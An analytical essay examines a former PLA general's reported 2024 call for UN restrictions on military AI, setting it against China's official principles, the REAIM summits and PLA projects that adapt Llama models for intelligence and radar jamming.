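In September 2024 He Lei called for the United Nations to restrict the use of artificial intelligence in warfare. The evidence is one sentence in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Cheung cites a 13 September report by Sina Finance, a Chinese business news site, but does not quote He Lei or say where he spoke.

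Cheung does not report why He Lei asked for restrictions. He Lei may have been thinking of weapons that choose their own targets, or of software that hurries commanders into bad decisions. It is also unclear whether he wanted a treaty, or which military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, planning and supply, he would accept. He may have said more on other occasions.

### A minor subject for him

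The date suggests the occasion was the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, which ran from 12 to 14 September and which He Lei attended. If he did speak about AI there, it was a small part of what he said. On the first day he gave an interview about the South China Sea, Taiwan and contacts with the American military (Li and Guo, 2024, *China welcomes diverse opinions at BXF, seeks harmony while upholding core interests*). The next day he gave a speech on how China and the United States could get along.

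Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024) reports that the risks he put first in the speech concerned Taiwan, the South China Sea and the East China Sea. He said competition between China and the US should be like a race in which each runner keeps to his own track, not like a boxing match. AI would have fitted easily into a speech about managing risks, and a newspaper's summary can leave things out, so he may still have mentioned it.

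He Lei had earlier opportunities to discuss military AI too. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks countries to be cautious about military AI. He Lei spoke to CGTN at that year's forum less than two weeks later, but the reporter asked him about the war between Israel and the Palestinians, the South China Sea and the United States.

He had said little about AI to the PLA's press either. When he explained the revised National Defence Law to 81.cn in 2021, he did not include AI among the new areas of security he named. In the 2022 interview with 潘, he used the word "intelligentized" (*zhinenghua*) once, when discussing high-tech ways of teaching the public about national security.

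The party congress report he was explaining in that interview called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. That passage is in the report's chapter on the military, while most of the questions were about its chapter on national security. But Pan also asked what the armed forces should contribute, and He Lei did not bring up AI in his answer, although an officer with a strong interest in it could have done so.

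### How he came to the subject

He Lei is not known to have said what led him to military AI, but his career gave him plenty of contact with it. He worked under a computer scientist at the Academy and helped to run the Xiangshan Forum, where military AI has come up more than once. Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that some delegates at an earlier meeting thought AI was making armed conflict more likely and widening the technological gap between countries. Yao Yunzhu, the Academy's former specialist on the United States, was among those who discussed it.

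He Lei may well have learnt about AI from these colleagues and debates. But everyone who helped run the Academy or went regularly to the forum had the same exposure, so it does not explain why he took up the subject when he did.

A simpler explanation is the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that South Korea hosted that week, on 9 and 10 September. It was the second in a series that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's "blueprint for action", but China, which sent a delegation, did not. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that countries should agree on standards for military AI through dialogue and build an "open, just and effective" mechanism for governing it.

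He Lei was meeting reporters in Beijing on 12 September, and one of them may have asked him about the summit. If so, his answer was useful to China, which had just declined to endorse a text from outside the United Nations. His call for the UN to set the limits made that refusal look like a preference about the venue. This explanation is based only on the dates, but it does not require him to have had a long-standing interest in AI.

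### China's official position

Chinese diplomats had been asking for rules since at least December 2021. That month China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reports that Li opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. In November 2023 the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, said the weapon systems concerned must always remain under human control, according to 81.cn.

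China gave a fuller account in 2025, after the UN General Assembly had asked governments for their views. In the English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) wrote that military AI should remain "secure, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese text, China's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, sets out five principles:

1. **Prudence.** Countries, especially major powers, may develop legitimate defence capabilities, but should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or harm the reasonable security interests of others. They should avoid misjudgements and prevent an arms race.
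2. **People first.** Humans bear the final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems.
3. **AI for good.** Military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and reduce harm to civilians.
4. **Agile governance.** Governments should assess risks early, train personnel and limit the spread of dangerous technology, without obstructing innovation or peaceful use.
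5. **Multilateralism.** The United Nations should have a role in making the rules.

The second principle depends on which weapon systems are "relevant", and the text does not define them. In 2018, while He Lei was still at the Academy, China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons to the members of the same convention. It listed five features, including that no human intervenes at any point in the weapon's operation and that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so banning it would rule out very little.

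The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, warns against treating China as a leading defender of humanitarian law. Chinese delegates insist on human control, but they support a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries have agreed on definitions and scope. They want to negotiate in the convention's group of government experts because the major powers belong to it. The group works by consensus, so any of those powers can block an agreement.

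China accepted one narrower and clearer limit in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, used stronger language than the ministry had before. A reporter had asked him about reports that the US Department of War wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. China Daily (2026) reports that Jiang criticised letting AI influence war decisions too much and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said that such choices weakened ethical restraint and accountability in war and could let the technology run out of control.

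China asks for responsible use of military AI, and none of this amounts to opposing the technology as such. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

He Lei's reported statement matches the official position on the need for limits and the role of the United Nations, the only two points it covers. "Restrictions" sounds firmer than Mao's "consensus" on standards, but the word comes from Cheung's English summary and may not be a close translation. Cheung also reports that he asked for limits on the application of AI in warfare, whereas Chinese officials have called for caution in developing it as well. That difference could equally come from the summary.

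There are no statements by He Lei on human control, humanitarian law or military advantage to compare. He has defended official policy on nearly every other subject, so he would probably endorse all five principles if asked.

### Asking for rules while building military AI

Cheung writes that He Lei's appeal might suggest that China wants to reduce the risks of military AI, but that "the opposite is true", because China is using AI to strengthen its own forces.

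The PLA is making a large effort to build AI into its forces and its way of fighting, a process it calls intelligentization. To study the direction and difficulties of this effort, the American research organisation RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals with PLA affiliations.

Some of the work comes from the Academy, He Lei's former institution. Cheung describes ChatBIT, a model that researchers there made from Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. They adapted it to analyse publicly available intelligence and answer military questions, although Meta's licence forbids military use. In their tests, ChatBIT did better than Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama. For example, it correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. But the scores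 they used mainly measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of how useful ChatBIT would be to an army.

ChatBIT does not obviously conflict with any of the five principles, since it answers questions and doesn't control weapons. Several other uses Cheung lists, such as translation and predicting when equipment will fail, don't obviously conflict with them either.

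Other projects come closer to the uses of AI that Jiang criticised. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, simulated an aircraft defending itself by jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall settings and a second AI system adjusted the jamming in real time, which raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. Jamming radar does not kill anyone, but a pilot could hardly approve every adjustment. PLA experts also want AI that can plan missions autonomously and help commanders decide. If China held itself to the standard it set for the United States, Jiang's objection to AI with too much influence over war decisions could also apply to those uses.

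China answers in its first principle that a country can build a legitimate defence and still be prudent. At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2025, military experts told Huanqiu that the PLA had to take the lead in intelligentization, and that China would remain a defender of world peace even with the most advanced unmanned weapons. He Lei reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons in his 2024 CGTN interview, opposing nuclear war but defending China's arsenal as a way to break the nuclear monopoly.

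So Cheung's conclusion is too strong. China can want better military AI and also want rules for every country's military AI. Governments often negotiate limits on weapons they have, and a government that gave one up on its own would have little to bargain with.

The weakness of China's answer is that outsiders can't easily check it. Everyone would know if China broke its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but a promise to be prudent with AI is much vaguer. An inspector can't readily tell whether a drone needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

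The principles might also restrict China less than its main rival, the United States. The United States has the stronger armed forces overall, so a rule against "absolute" advantage constrains it first. China would not accept that a rule protecting other countries' sovereignty applied to Taiwan.

In February 2026, the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding declaration with more detailed commitments. It affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed, but China and the United States did not.

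Much of that text resembles China's own principles, so its content alone probably doesn't explain why China refused. China may have wanted the United Nations to take charge, as He Lei did in 2024, or it may have been unwilling to commit while the United States stayed out. Either way, the refusal weakened Jiang's criticism of the United States a month later.

Action through the UN is slow too. In *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Yang reports on a Beijing lecture by Robin Geiss, the director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who thought a major global convention unlikely in the short term and urged governments and industry to hold practical talks instead. A retired PLA colonel in the same report wanted the United States and China to lead on the rules. He Lei's emphasis is different, but the UN is unlikely to restrict military AI as he asked until those two countries agree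 on what to restrict.
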